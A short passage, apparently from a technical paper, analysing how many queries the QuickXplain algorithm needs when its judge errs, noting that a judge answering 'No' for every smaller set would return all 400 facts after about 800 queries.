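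The query count depends least on the judge. The standard version of QuickXplain takes at least one fact from every block it splits, whatever the judge answers, so the earlier bound still holds if k is the size of the returned set. But errors can make that set very large. A judge that detected the leak in the full list but answered "No" for every smaller set would make QuickXplain return all 400 facts after about 800 queries.
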